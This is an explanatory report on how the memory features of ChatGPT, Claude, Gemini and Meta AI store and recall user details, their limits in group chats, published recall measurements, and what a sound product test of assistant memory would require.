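ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, mostly saved details when users told it to. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and writes memories without being asked. On 4 June, Bonifacic (2026) reported a much-improved version in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The new version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over (OpenAI, *Dreaming*).

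According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It doesn't keep every detail, and it looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve the reply.

Claude saves its memory as separate topics while the user is chatting. The older version, which some business customers still have, summarises their chats every 24 hours. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their past conversations, a form of retrieval described in Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health. If that includes allergies, a tester who planted Leila's peanut allergy might conclude that Claude's memory is poor when a privacy setting had kept the detail from being stored.

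Gemini can save details when users ask it to and refer to past chats, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. 9to5Google (2026) reported that in February 2026 Google began offering the ability to refer to past chats to free users outside Europe. Android Authority later found that Gemini Live, the spoken version, had gained the same ability.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature searches a user's email and photos. Venkatachary (2026) notes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that this material often far exceeds the million tokens that Gemini 3 can read at once. Google's software therefore has to select a small part of it for each reply, which the company calls "context packing".

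According to Meta, Meta AI saves a detail when the user asks it to or when it identifies one as relevant, then displays "Memory updated". It shares those details across a person's linked accounts. Help Net Security's *Meta AI in WhatsApp organizes chats and reopens privacy issues* reports that the assistant now keeps each WhatsApp conversation with it in a separate thread but still shares memory between threads unless the user turns that off.

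### Little memory of group chats

These products offer much less for groups. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) states that the group chats introduced in November 2025 neither used personal memory nor created new memories. ChatGPT could follow the dinner discussion inside the group, but it couldn't carry Leila's allergy into a later chat. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join group chats from 9 July 2026, with existing chats becoming read-only later.

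Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a similar limit, in which Meta AI remembers details from one-to-one chats but not from groups. Factly reports that, according to WhatsApp's help page, Meta can read only group messages that mention Meta AI or that somebody shares with it. If Jonas wrote about the peanuts without mentioning the assistant, it would never receive his message. A wrong answer about Leila would then result from limited access rather than a failure of memory. Anthropic's and Google's guides to memory don't mention group chats.

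So most group benchmarks test an ability that these products barely offer yet. People probably more often tell an assistant about their friends in a private chat, where it still has to keep the friends' details separate from the user's. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, is supposed to do this. According to the feature description in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), which is not a test result, Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner party invitations.

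### Measurements since 2024

Few recall tests published since August 2024 have used the products themselves. The main figures for ChatGPT come from OpenAI, which compared the memory it offered paying users in three successive years. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* give the scores, but neither includes a 2024 figure for how well the memory stayed current.

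| What OpenAI tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current as time passes | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large, and ChatGPT plausibly remembers much better than it did in 2024. But OpenAI's announcement describes the tests mainly through examples. It doesn't include the questions, how many there were or how long the histories were, so nobody else can repeat the tests. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same model generated the answers in all three years. If each year's memory was tested with that year's model, some of the improvement comes from the model.

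OpenAI's 41.5% for 2024 is also well below the 57.7% and 71.1% that Wu and colleagues measured that August. One likely reason is how the requests are worded. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT has to recall the camera, its housing and the flashes without being asked about them directly. The two sets of scores therefore can't be treated as a single trend. OpenAI's examples also all concern one user's own details, so they don't show whether ChatGPT can keep several people's details apart.

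*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study by outside researchers, compared the memories ChatGPT had saved about real users with the conversations that produced them. It found that most entries repeated or faithfully paraphrased what the user had said, but some went slightly beyond it. For example, when one participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT recorded that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet".

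This is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely invents memories, but it doesn't measure how much ChatGPT remembers. The researchers checked whether each stored entry was true to the conversation, so they couldn't detect facts that ChatGPT had failed to store. If ChatGPT stored only "likes Thai food" from the dinner chat, that entry could be accurate even though ChatGPT hadn't stored the allergy.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used ChatGPT logs to study health privacy. The logs mark each point where ChatGPT updated its saved memories. To separate memories that users had requested from those ChatGPT had saved on its own, the researchers searched the message just before each update for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for typing errors. Researchers testing recall could use the same marks to check whether ChatGPT recorded a planted fact. The method may work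 less well for ChatGPT's newer memory, because a background process can change it outside any conversation.

### Details attached to the wrong person

Google acknowledges that Gemini mixes people up. Venkatachary reports that, in testing, the model attributed family members' interests to the user. In one example, a user buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother's birthday, and Gemini later suggests similar concerts to the user. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might assume that the parent loves golf, when the son is the one who plays.

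Recording the speaker of each message wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because a receipt or a photo has no speaker. The receipt has the account holder's name on it, but the purchase reflects someone else's interest. An assistant that searches email and photos as well as chats can therefore attribute details to the wrong person in more ways than the group benchmarks cover.

Venkatachary also lists errors that resemble the benchmark results on outdated details. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user mentioned not usually eating steak. Google gives no rates for these errors, so the list is useful for deciding what to test but not for judging how reliable Gemini is.

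Memories can also disappear when a company changes its software. Anthropic told users that if they thought Claude had forgotten something in the move to its new memory, they could export the old version until 9 September 2026 and paste it back in. *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asks for a way to pin exact memories so that ChatGPT can't rewrite or merge them. The post expresses one user's loss of confidence and doesn't document an error, though rewriting was the fault that Wu and colleagues saw in 2024.

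The best record of real mistakes in group chats is probably the set of 97 complaints that Hu and colleagues collected for GroupAssistBench. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only mistakes that a group member noticed and objected to.

### What a sound product test would need

Product tests are rare partly because entering the conversations takes so long. The shorter version of LongMemEval has 500 questions with about 48 sessions each, or about 24,000 sessions. If each session took five minutes to enter, testing one product would take 2,000 hours. A smaller test takes less time but is less precise. The 2024 study had a margin of error of about 10 points, and cutting that to 5 would take about 400 questions.

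The product may also change during a test. ChatGPT's memory changed in June 2026 and Claude's in August, and the features a user gets can depend on plan, country and settings. Testers therefore need to record these along with the date and the model, and finish each comparison quickly. They also need to wait long enough between the last session and the question. Otherwise a product that updates its memory in the background may fail only because the update hasn't happened yet.

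Each history needs to start without memories from earlier ones. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deletions may not take effect immediately. Creating a new account for each history is safer than clearing an old one, but it takes more work.

Results are harder to explain when testers can't see everything an assistant draws on. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and that the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. If ChatGPT leaves out Leila's allergy, a tester may be unable to tell whether it never stored the fact, failed to find it, or found it but didn't use it. Claude lists all its saved topics, which helps, but it can also search old chats, so it may answer correctly using a fact that isn't on the list.

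Two extra conditions would make the scores easier to interpret. Asking the same questions with memory turned off would show how many the product answers correctly by guessing. Pasting the whole history into one chat would show how many it can answer without remembering anything between conversations. The 2024 study included a version of the second condition but not the first.

A group test would also need a separate account for each member, so that the product receives real identities instead of names typed by one person. Testers would have to record which messages the assistant could read. On WhatsApp, they would need to run the dinner chat at least twice, once with Jonas mentioning Meta AI in his message about the peanuts and once without the mention.
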